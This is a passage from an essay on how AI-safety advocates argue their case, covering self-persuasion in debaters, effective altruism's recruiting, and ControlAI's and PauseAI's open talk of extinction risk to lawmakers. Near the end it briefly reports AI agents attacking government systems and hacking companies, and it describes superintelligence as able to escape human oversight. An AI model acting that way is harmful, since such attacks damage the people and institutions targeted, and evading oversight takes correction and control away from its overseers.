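| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the side's chances in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online competitions only) |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 step (could be chance) | 0.2 step |

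These gaps are between two groups that moved in opposite directions, so an advocate who argues only one side should expect her own view to shift by about half the gap. If she first put the chance that AI would cause mass unemployment at 30%, that shift would take her to about 34%.

The shift was small but persistent. About 80% of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs was still there the next day, and raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among the more experienced debaters and 10 among the rest, but experience did not reduce misplaced confidence in their side's chances. The competitions' adjudicators, who are experienced debaters, predicted the bias and somewhat overestimated its effect on factual beliefs, so knowing about the bias probably isn't enough to prevent it.

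A two-day competition doesn't show what years of campaigning do. The effect might build up with repetition or level off after the first week. The effect measured at the competition was also about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies.

A more benign explanation is that the advocate learns that the argument is good. Preparing talks about jobs requires reading about jobs, and an advocate who first learns of the missing white-collar jobs that way might have good reason to worry more. But learning can't explain most of what happened to the debaters. The two sides moved apart on the same facts, so if one side got closer to the truth, the other got further from it. Debaters also had about a 65% chance of winning the accuracy prize, compared with 69% for adjudicators, who answered the same questions without a side to defend, though the adjudicators may simply have known more.

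Debaters' views shifted partly because they searched harder for arguments on their own side. They thought of almost one more argument for their side than for the other, and apparently did not allow for the uneven search. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this explains 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. Hearing the other side's case for an hour taught debaters new arguments but did not bring the two sides noticeably closer.

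Unlike the debaters, who could not research their topics, an advocate can spend a year reading the evidence on both sides. To check whether her view changed because of the evidence or because she talked herself into a new one, she could write down her estimate of job losses before the campaign starts, and later compare her new estimate with that of a colleague who has read the same research but doesn't campaign.

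Donations changed much less than beliefs did, which suggests that arguing a case changes people's view of the facts more easily than their priorities. An advocate who talks about jobs every day is therefore more likely to start overestimating job losses than to stop caring about extinction. In the earlier invented example, job losses counted for 5 points in favor of a testing law whose drawbacks counted for 20, so their weight would have to quadruple before jobs alone could justify the law. If it did, the jobs pitch would meet Rawls' standard of sincerity, even if repetition alone had changed the advocate's mind.

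People who cite the risk of extinction every day are under the same pressure. Self-persuasion is therefore a reason to discount the confidence of any full-time advocate, but not by itself a reason to prefer candour.

### Whom an argument attracts

Masley thinks that campaigners who knowingly use bad statistics will attract people who think lazily about AI, especially those unwilling to question the statistics. He expects this to be particularly harmful to AI safety, which depends on good judgment about very uncertain matters. He has no data on who joins, and says no AI safety group he knows of recruits this way. His warning applies only to arguments campaigners know to be weak. An accurate argument about entry-level office jobs would not obviously attract careless people.

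He worries more specifically about complaints that AI wastes energy and water. In his experience, people who believe them often also believe that AI is useless, since it is hard to see the same chatbot prompt as both a shocking waste and a sign of remarkable power. A movement that recruits through these complaints could fill up with people who are unusually reluctant to believe that AI could become dangerously powerful.

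Masley also makes a broader case for honest argument. He imagines someone in the 1930s who hears about the discovery of the neutron and foresees nuclear weapons, but cannot know which policies would make them safer. If that person wins supporters with rhetorical tricks, people with rival theories have just as much reason to do the same. The debate then splits into hostile camps that cannot adjust when the facts change. He thinks people who make claims as strange as those about advanced AI need to be especially careful about claims that anyone can check. One reader replied that honesty had won them over, but that its benefits are hard to show because no matter how honest effective altruists are, critics invent stories about them.

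### From global poverty to AI

Effective altruism has long attracted people through one cause and directed many of them to another. Critics such as Gleiberman call this a deliberate strategy. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher hostile to the movement, cites old forum posts to support the charge. In 2011 a high-school student remarked that one of the movement's careers groups always seemed to talk about "lives saved". Someone Weiss-Blatt describes as a leader of the movement replied that this was the right public message, and that the group should let "hardcore members hear about x-risk". Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA", and the blogger Scott Alexander made much the same point that year.

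These posts show that some influential members recommended substitution, but they do not establish Weiss-Blatt's conclusion that the founders planned from the start to mislead people. She chose the quotations, and some describe events rather than a plan. For example, William MacAskill, one of the founders, observed in 2012 that newcomers who began with poverty or animal suffering often found the arguments about existential risk convincing. Other members tried to avoid misleading newcomers. A 2019 guide to introducing the movement warned that mentioning only one or two popular causes might do so, and recommended mentioning a wide range.

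Some recruits felt misled. Sam Hilton, a former community builder, wrote in 2020 that a careers coach had seemed to have a hidden agenda of pushing Hilton towards AI. In *Should EA introductions be more transparent*, a 2025 forum post, an organiser of a student group in Bath describes a member interested in conservation and plant biology who went to a student conference, found that about half the organisations there worked on AI, and wondered whether the movement had much to offer her. The organiser admits to mentioning climate change and pandemics before AI when talking to passing students. A commenter replied that the movement promises to compare causes fairly, not to fund them equally. These anecdotes can't show how many recruits felt the same way.

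In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered a question about changing causes had changed their main cause since joining effective altruism. Of those who had changed and named their original cause, 57% had started with global poverty, so roughly a quarter of all 1,944 had moved away from it. Among people who now put the long-term future first, a category that includes extinction risk, 55% had changed cause, while 84% of those who put poverty first had never changed.

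These figures give some support to recruiting through a popular cause, since many people who came for something else ended up working to protect the long-term future. They also show that the cause that first attracts people can keep influencing them. After adjusting for other differences, people who had joined through The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving to the world's poor, were 16 percentage points more likely than others to put poverty first. However, people may have chosen the route that already suited them, and the statistical model explained only about 15% of the variation in priorities.

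Highly engaged members care more about AI than casual ones do, and the Bath organiser takes this as a sign that people's priorities shift as they become more involved. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* reports that in the 2022 survey, 47% of highly engaged members gave their top rating only to long-term causes and 13% only to near-term ones such as poverty. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26% and 31%.

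But the same pattern could arise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60 people join because of poverty and 40 because of AI, and 10 of the first group and 30 of the second become highly engaged. Three quarters of the engaged members would then favour AI. *Have EA priorities changed over time*, an analysis of earlier surveys, could not determine whether veterans had changed their views about poverty or had been less interested in it from the start. The 2019 answers show that many people did convert, but a survey of members misses anyone who felt tricked and left.

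### Why people join and leave

Most members say they joined effective altruism more for its general principles than for any particular cause. In a follow-up survey of about 600 people, which ended in January 2024, Elsey and Moss also asked whether people would have joined if the movement had done little about the cause that interested them most at the time. About 57% thought they probably would have, and 32% probably not. People are not very good at answering such questions about themselves, but the answers suggest that poverty was essential for some recruits and only an example for many others.

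This makes effective altruism an unreliable guide for a campaign about data centres. Effective altruists join to find the best way of doing good, so they have already agreed, in principle, to change causes if the arguments are strong enough. A resident who joins a campaign to keep a data centre away from a school has made no such commitment and would probably be harder to interest in the risk of extinction.

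The evidence on why people leave is thinner. For *Retention in EA* (2021), West asked about 20 people, mostly group organisers, why committed members leave. Eleven said that people cannot find a way to contribute, and only one mentioned disagreement over causes. Friends and community were the most common reason for staying. This suggests that few people leave because of a bait and switch, but West was asking organisers about other people's motives. The conservation student could also be counted among those who cannot find a way to contribute, if she left because nobody wanted to fund work on plants.

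In Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*, 304 of 398 members gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the movement in the winter of 2023–24. Of those 304, 22% named the choice of causes as very important, and 16% named too much focus on AI, existential risk or the long term. The two groups overlapped heavily. A substantial minority disliked the movement's priorities, but that doesn't mean they had been misled about them.

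### Leading with extinction changes who joins too

In February 2022, AI safety researcher Neel Nanda proposed a more direct introduction to effective altruism. *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk* argued that two claims were enough to justify most of what the movement asked people to do. The claims were that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime, and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, so the case does not depend on people not yet born.

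Nanda wanted to replace the moral philosophy in many introductions, such as the claim that future people matter as much as present ones. Each added claim gives a listener another chance to disagree. He doubted some of these claims himself, so his proposed pitch led with his own main reason. For a colleague who cares most about the trillions of people who might live in the future, the same pitch would lead with a secondary reason, though a strong one, so it could be substitution.

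He acknowledged that his pitch would change the movement. Recruits might accept that AI and pandemics are urgent without learning to compare causes, and so might not notice if a more important cause came along. He pointed out that a similarly simple pitch in the early days might have produced a movement against global poverty that never took up existential risk. He accepted this drawback, but still wanted people to learn to compare causes later.

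Some commenters thought the pitch would also mislead people, by barely mentioning members who work on poverty or animals. Another objected that a large risk does not justify a career unless recruits also believe that somebody has a good plan for reducing it. Nanda intended the pitch for conversations of at least ten minutes with people who were already interested, and he offered no data on how many of them it would persuade. It might attract fewer people than a pitch about poverty, but those who joined would be less likely to be surprised by a conference full of AI organisations.

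### When everyone softens their view

Advocates who hide their main reason from the public may end up hiding it from one another. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, he argues that this misleads everyone about what other people think. A widely disliked policy or regime can then survive because each opponent feels alone, and collapse suddenly when a few people speak up. Kuran used this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

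Suppose 60 of a movement's 100 members fear extinction most, but only 10 of them tell their colleagues. Someone who takes silence for disagreement will conclude that 10% of members fear extinction most.

Ten of the others would speak up if they heard 15 colleagues do so, 20 would need to hear 20, and the last 20 would need to hear 40. With 10 people speaking, nobody else joins in. But if five of those waiting for 15 speak up anyway, the total reaches 15 and the other five in their group follow, making 20. That brings in the next 20 people and then the last 20, so all 60 speak. If only four had spoken early, the total would have stayed at 14.

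The example shows how much can depend on a few frank people, but nobody knows what the real thresholds are. People also probably hide their views less inside effective altruism, whose members have discussed AI risk on public forums for years, than in the Washington policy offices where Orpheus found that people discouraged directness. A survey could measure the problem by asking members what they fear most and how many of their colleagues they think would give the same answer.

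In the Rethink Priorities survey, 31% of respondents had similarly stopped referring to "EA" (effective altruism) while continuing to promote its projects or ideas. The survey followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, one of the movement's largest donors, was convicted of fraud. Respondents who dropped the name weren't necessarily hiding a fear of extinction, but anyone who judged support for the movement by how often colleagues mentioned it would have underestimated that support.

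*The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that people working on AI safety need not advertise the movement that inspired them, but objects that some have disparaged it. In Kuran's terms, disparagement is more misleading than silence, because colleagues who hear it will count the speaker as an opponent.

Concealment can also affect recruitment. If people who joined because of jobs hear their leaders talk only about jobs, they will reasonably assume that the movement exists to protect jobs, and they will recruit others on that basis. After a few years, the founders, who are worried about extinction, could be a minority in their own organisation even if nobody has refuted their arguments.

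### Letting people argue what they believe

A movement can avoid much of this if its members have different reasons of their own. A union organiser could talk about jobs, a parent about chatbots and a virologist about pathogens, while people who fear extinction talk about extinction. None would have to pretend, and each would be well placed to answer objections.

A movement can stay mixed in this way for years. In the 2022 survey of effective altruists, 38% gave their top rating only to long-term causes, 21% only to near-term ones and 26% to both. A commenter on Nanda's post described three overlapping communities as a Venn diagram with seven sections, and favoured supporting the people in every section without expecting them to commit to the others.

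Sincere speakers may also persuade better. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier laboratory experiment, by two of the researchers behind the debating study, that manipulated how confident people were about their performance on a test. Greater confidence made them more persuasive. In the debating competitions, people whose existing beliefs suited the side they drew scored slightly higher, though this could easily be due to chance.

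But somebody has to choose the speakers. Suppose a donor who fears extinction reads the message tests and pays for nine speakers who worry about jobs and one who worries about extinction. All ten are sincere, but the donor has picked the leading argument for its appeal, just as a single advocate might. Audiences would still need to know the donor's main reason to predict what the campaign will ask for next, and most recruits would still come because of jobs. If every donor made the same choice, very few people would make the case about extinction.

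## Stating extinction risk openly: the argument and the results so far

Some advocates raise extinction risk first, with legislators as well as with friends. They think this is more honest and more effective than starting with a popular cause and bringing up extinction later. ControlAI has taken this approach with lawmakers since December 2024, six months after its deepfakes campaign ended, so there are now some results to compare with the message tests.

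### Softened statements and frank speakers

In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour describe reasoning they had often heard from colleagues. These colleagues thought it would be best if companies stopped trying to build AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, but believed that this would not happen and that anyone who demanded it would look extreme and lose influence over milder measures that might pass. They concluded that it was better to argue for those measures and be tactical about the rest, without telling an outright lie.

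Leahy and Alfour call this lying. By their definition, people lie whenever they hide a belief in a way that predictably gives others a false one, whatever they intend. In the most popular comment on the post, a reader objected that most people would call such conduct misleading rather than lying, and that arguing for a second-best policy need not even be misleading. For example, the reader wrote, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as they don't misrepresent what they would prefer. The correction is fair, but much of the complaint still holds, because Leahy and Alfour were writing about people who did hide their preference.

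Their other argument, which doesn't depend on what counts as a lie, is that softened statements make frank speakers look extreme. When they called for a halt, people told them they were a minority even within AI safety. They blamed colleagues who privately wanted a halt but were much louder in support of "responsible scaling policies", under which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The research group ARC had presented its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. AI companies could then point to experts who took this middle position whenever someone asked them to stop.

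An advocate who softens their message therefore keeps some influence but makes things harder for those who speak plainly. Leahy and Alfour admit that people who start being frank will suffer for it in the short term, but they expect frankness to prove worthwhile if many people do it together, including staff at AI companies. Advocates of moderate policies could reply that the contrast also helps them, since a legislator may accept outside testing more readily when someone else is demanding a halt. Whether that is a good result depends on whether the moderate policy is enough. Leahy and Alfour put the chance that everyone dies without a halt at more than 10%, so they see little value in a policy that makes continued AI development more respectable.

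### Confidence and shame

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. His mainly psychological argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) is that listeners copy the speaker's attitude. If advocates mention extinction as though it were shameful to believe in it, listeners treat them as though it is. If they talk about it as a serious danger that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies also acknowledge, listeners are more likely to take it seriously.

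He describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity. The official thought this could begin in as little as three years.

A commenter called Buck thought the story showed which beliefs go over well with some officials, not how anyone should express them. He also warned against treating a claim as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener, who may feel stupid or take the speaker for an ideologue. Soares agreed that speakers should take their listeners' beliefs into account, and said he wasn't asking anyone to pretend to be certain. His test is whether speakers have plainly named what they see as the key issue. The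 laboratory finding that confident people persuade better gives his psychological claim some support, though that experiment dealt with confidence about test scores.

Another commenter, who was less pessimistic, could not honestly say "this should stop" without specifying what kind of stop. The commenter pointed out that Iranian leftists had been sure the Shah's regime should end, but what followed depended on how it ended. This is a good reason to be specific about policy, but it doesn't justify talking about bioweapons instead of extinction risk.

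Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped write it, thought it was slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares had advised the drafters to name the threat of extinction and ask for much stronger rules. As he describes it, the bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports, which is an oddly small request from people who think everyone may die. He noted that Ted Cruz warned about falling behind China and J. D. Vance warned that the bill would protect established companies, and concluded that politicians had never understood its purpose.

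He concedes that the veto fits both theories. In the comments, he recalled telling the drafters that a franker bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he allowed that hindsight might have made him remember his advice too favourably. His case for candour is therefore partly that losing some votes now would help win more important ones later. Buck doubted this was a good trade, since he thought even the milder bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

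### MIRI's blunt book

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and chose to say so bluntly rather than ask for something more palatable. The best-known product of this strategy is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller in September 2025.

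Before publication, Soares treated the search for endorsements as a test of how people respond to the argument. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Almost everyone they reached through a distant acquaintance, including the economist Ben Bernanke, thought the issue at least deserved discussion, and most of them endorsed the book. But most cold emails to celebrities went unanswered, and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

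Seven people are too few to support a general conclusion, and someone can praise a book as important without accepting the claim in its title. The response from politicians is more useful to a campaigner. Most elected officials declined to comment, and by the summer of 2025 none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. This suggests that a frank argument can persuade officials long before they will vote accordingly.

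The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was impressed by the endorsements, but warned that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. Buck thought Washington had changed mostly because AI had become more capable. Soares thought this was only part of the reason, because the congressional staff he began meeting in the summer of 2023 were already receptive enough that he proposed the book.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

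Alfour, who designed ControlAI's campaign, thinks that most lawmakers have never heard the case for extinction risk, and that policy organisations wrongly act as if lawmakers had heard it and needed persuading. In Alfour's view, the hard part is getting lawmakers' attention and informing them, and persuasion is the easiest step because they want to stay alive like everyone else. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction, and some had recommended that it talk about current issues. In February 2026 Alfour reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, that 112 had backed its campaign, and that the House of Lords had held two debates on the subject in January.

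A critic on LessWrong counted only about 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories, with the rest in the unelected House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the MPs at random. One, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, had given a speech on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people), but AI did not seem to be among his main concerns. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or comments on deepfakes, Grok's fake nude images and the effect of data centres on the climate. The critic thought 35 signatures unremarkable, because 33 MPs had signed a motion that same month that the critic took as a sign of general dislike of AI. Another commenter added that getting politicians to sign a vague statement takes only attention and information, but getting them to pass a law that stops companies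 from making a lot of money takes real persuasion.

Alfour replied that the experts had predicted lawmakers would not listen, but that lawmakers had listened. Alfour added that the critic had ignored the briefings and the two debates. The critic apologised for missing the debates but pointed out that the Lords has little power and discusses several subjects every working day.

The 112 signatures refute a prediction that all politicians will avoid the subject. But Alfour had also claimed that ControlAI's approach works better than alternatives such as supporting the government's AI Security Institute, and the signatures cannot show that.

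The statement's wording also gives the critic some support, because a lawmaker can sign it without personally predicting extinction. It says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. But extinction is in the first sentence, so anyone who reads the statement will know what ControlAI fears, whereas the politicians who backed its deepfakes campaign were given no such warning.

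lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, written with a co-author, gives fuller figures. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, almost equally divided between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. About three members of staff had done the briefing, starting with no parliamentary contacts.

They compare the campaign with eight others, including Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill and won the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI won about 70 a year at Westminster. Both writers declare a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded. The comparison also doesn't show whether ControlAI's message or its method won the support. Three persistent people might have collected as many signatures for a statement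 on chatbots and children by offering to brief every lawmaker.

### From signatures to a bill

Alfour has said the aim is a series of public political actions, each harder and more important than the last. ControlAI's British supporters have since made some progress toward this.

| Date | What lawmakers did | How many | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2026 | Signed ControlAI's statement | 125, including about 46 MPs | Binding rules for the most powerful AI, without details |
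| March 2026 | Backed an amendment to a cyber security bill | 11 MPs | A power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency |
| September 2026 | Wrote to the prime minister | More than 70 MPs and peers | A British ban on superintelligence and an international agreement |

The September letter is much better evidence than the statement, because it backs a specific bill that the government opposes. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The bill, from Labour MP Alex Sobel, would ban developing or operating superintelligent AI. ControlAI drafted it, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, which adds that such bills very rarely become law.

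Lake has also answered the critic through his work in Parliament. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported on 19 November that Lake was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on the subject that day. An MP who secures such a debate has made the subject one of his causes, regardless of what his Facebook page showed in February.

The government has moved less. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the power and data centres to build it and copyright law was an obstacle. A lawyer told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law.

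It is hard to say how much of the movement ControlAI caused. Breese links the pressure on ministers to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and to reports of AI agents attacking government systems in Australia, Canada and the United States. Coxon's warning was as frank as ControlAI's, so its effect is evidence for candour, but few campaigners can speak as someone who has just left an AI company.

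On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must remain in control of AI and proposed that independent experts check how developers manage the risks. In the transcript published by one of the committee's members (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), Burnham credits the AI Security Institute and conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and mentions a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks.

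This partly supports the critic, who had defended the institute against Alfour. In the passages Burnham read from its letter, the institute warned fairly directly that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but it referred only to "potentially significant consequences for harm", not to extinction. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before Burnham took over, which may have prepared officials for such a letter, but nothing in the transcript indicates that it did.

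Being frank about the danger also doesn't guarantee that supporters will agree on the remedy. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, interviewed Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who was leading the campaign's effort in Parliament. Berger called superintelligence an existential risk and wanted safeguards against it, but she also counted "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI as part of success. Britain could invest in medical AI without moving toward superintelligence, but a government could equally use her words to justify funding another competitor in the race to build it.

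### Canada and the United States

ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). It now says it has briefed more than 400 in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and claims over 30 Canadian supporters (ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*).

The Canadian result is impressive for such a small effort, since one staff member had met 100 lawmakers there in about nine months. The Canadian statement also asks for more than the British one. It calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, with checks on whether countries comply. ControlAI's list of backers includes Conservatives, several senators and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed on behalf of his party's members. The campaign also led to parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence, where ControlAI staff testified.

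In the United States, ControlAI has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. lgonza reports that in the first nine months or so, it met 18 members, as well as staff from over 90 offices, with little more than one full-time employee. ControlAI says it has also helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. It does not publish a total of supporters in Congress, so nobody can calculate a success rate to compare with the British one. Meetings alone are weak evidence that stating extinction risk openly works, since Orpheus got dozens of them while mostly talking about other threats.

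ControlAI's American office, which Leahy runs, also declines to support policies that do not deal with extinction risk, and names data-centre moratoriums as an example. It loses a large group of potential allies this way, but the legislators it contacts have little reason to wonder what it will ask for next.

### Whether more time explains the difference

Extinction ranked last in both surveys that compared it with other dangers, yet about half of the British lawmakers who met ControlAI and were not already supporters went on to sign. The obvious explanation is that a survey respondent sees only a few sentences, while a lawmaker in a briefing has time to ask how a computer program could kill anyone and hear an answer.

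It would also explain why the evening event at Harvard changed people's estimates far more than AI Impacts' short written arguments did. But the people at Harvard had chosen to attend, and the lawmakers had chosen to meet ControlAI. ControlAI had held about 160 meetings by May, and Britain has roughly 1,400 national and devolved legislators, so at most about one in nine had met its staff. The rest may have been less interested, or ControlAI may not have reached them yet.

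Lgonza's figures also suggest that an hour's conversation isn't always necessary. If 48.5% of 160 meetings produced a signature, about 78 signatures came from meetings. The other 47 or so signatories must have signed without a meeting or before it began. Lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Some of the rest may have read a long briefing or trusted a colleague who had already signed.

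The surveys also compared extinction with other arguments, whereas ControlAI's lawmakers heard one argument and decided whether to act on it. Suppose a short advertisement persuades 12 people in 100 when it is about jobs and 8 when it is about extinction, while an hour's briefing persuades 55 when it is about jobs and 50 when it is about extinction. Extinction would look weak in the survey and strong in the meeting, even though the jobs argument persuaded more people both times.

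To separate these explanations, a campaign could invite lawmakers to a general briefing on AI and randomly assign them to a version that leads with extinction or one that leads with child safety. The same people would present both versions and make the same request at the end. With 80 lawmakers in each group, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the experiment would miss a modest advantage for either argument but detect a large one.

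Even if time is the explanation, it helps only campaigns that have the time to spend. Three people working for 16 months to win 125 signatures spent about eight working days on each. If MPs were as easy to convince as the early signatories, the same team would need about three and a half years to persuade 326 of them, a majority of the Commons, and a team of 30 would need about four months. No campaign could brief the whole British electorate that way. A campaign could reasonably be frank with legislators for this reason and still be unsure what to say in a 30-second advertisement.

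### A march and a petition

A PauseAI protest in London drew about 300 people, while a petition against one local data centre collected 1,800 signatures. This seems to show that six times as many people will act on a nearby harm as on extinction.

The comparison shows very little, because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. If one in ten of the petitioners had travelled to a protest, 180 people would have come, fewer than PauseAI had. The residents also had a particular building to stop and neighbours to recruit, whereas PauseAI was asking for an international halt that no one in London could grant. A fair test would offer the same people a petition on each subject, or a march on each.

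PauseAI's growth is also relevant. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that when the British group's organiser began working on it nearly full time, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. Within about a year, the group had helped to organise the largest AI protest in the world and gathered 63 politicians' signatures for an open letter. Its partners in that protest may have brought people with other worries, so the growth may not all be due to fear of extinction.

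Commenting on Soares' post, another PauseAI organiser described campaigning on more popular causes with little success. The organiser had expected people who joined for any reason to come to care about extinction risk later, as people who give up meat for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The organiser now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything the group does.

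This is one person's account, and a post in a Facebook group is a weak test of a recruiting strategy. Artists may also have seen no reason to take their copyright dispute to an organisation called PauseAI. Still, the account illustrates how an argument can be popular without helping the group that borrows it.

### Opening with a shared concern

An advocate can also begin with something the listener already worries about and state their own main concern before the conversation ends. A staff member might say that her boss is worried about cyberattacks on hospitals. The advocate could discuss those, then say, "I worry about these too, but I'm most afraid that the next systems may be impossible to control." The staff member then knows the advocate's main concern and can ask about it or go back to hospitals.

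Soares accepts something close to this. In a footnote he suggests telling a senator what one believes, offering to explain the reasons if the senator is interested, and working together in the meantime wherever their interests overlap. But he would name the main reason at the outset, whereas in the Engagious script that worked with focus groups, loss of control came after jobs and data centres. Neither Soares nor Engagious compared the two orders. Opening with the shared concern may keep a sceptic listening, but if the meeting ends early or a journalist quotes only the opening, the audience won't hear the main reason.

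PauseAI stated extinction risk openly when it protested that Google DeepMind had broken promises made at an international AI summit in Seoul. The placards and speeches gave extinction as a main reason to care about the broken promises. The organiser who described the protest still considered it a compromise, because the promises probably would not decide whether humanity survives.

ControlAI's allies in Parliament have done much the same. Before his debate, Lake first described the benefits of AI, then systems that had hacked companies and breached government networks, and finally cited a warning that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence within the decade. In ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel explains the need for emergency powers in terms of coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the amendment itself defines superintelligence partly by its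 ability to escape human oversight.

Opening with a shared concern works most naturally when that concern is also evidence for extinction risk. An AI agent that breaks into a government database is a security problem today and an example of a system doing what its makers did not want, so an advocate can move from the first point to the second in a sentence. An advocate who opens with electricity bills has to change the subject to mention extinction, and the listener will notice.
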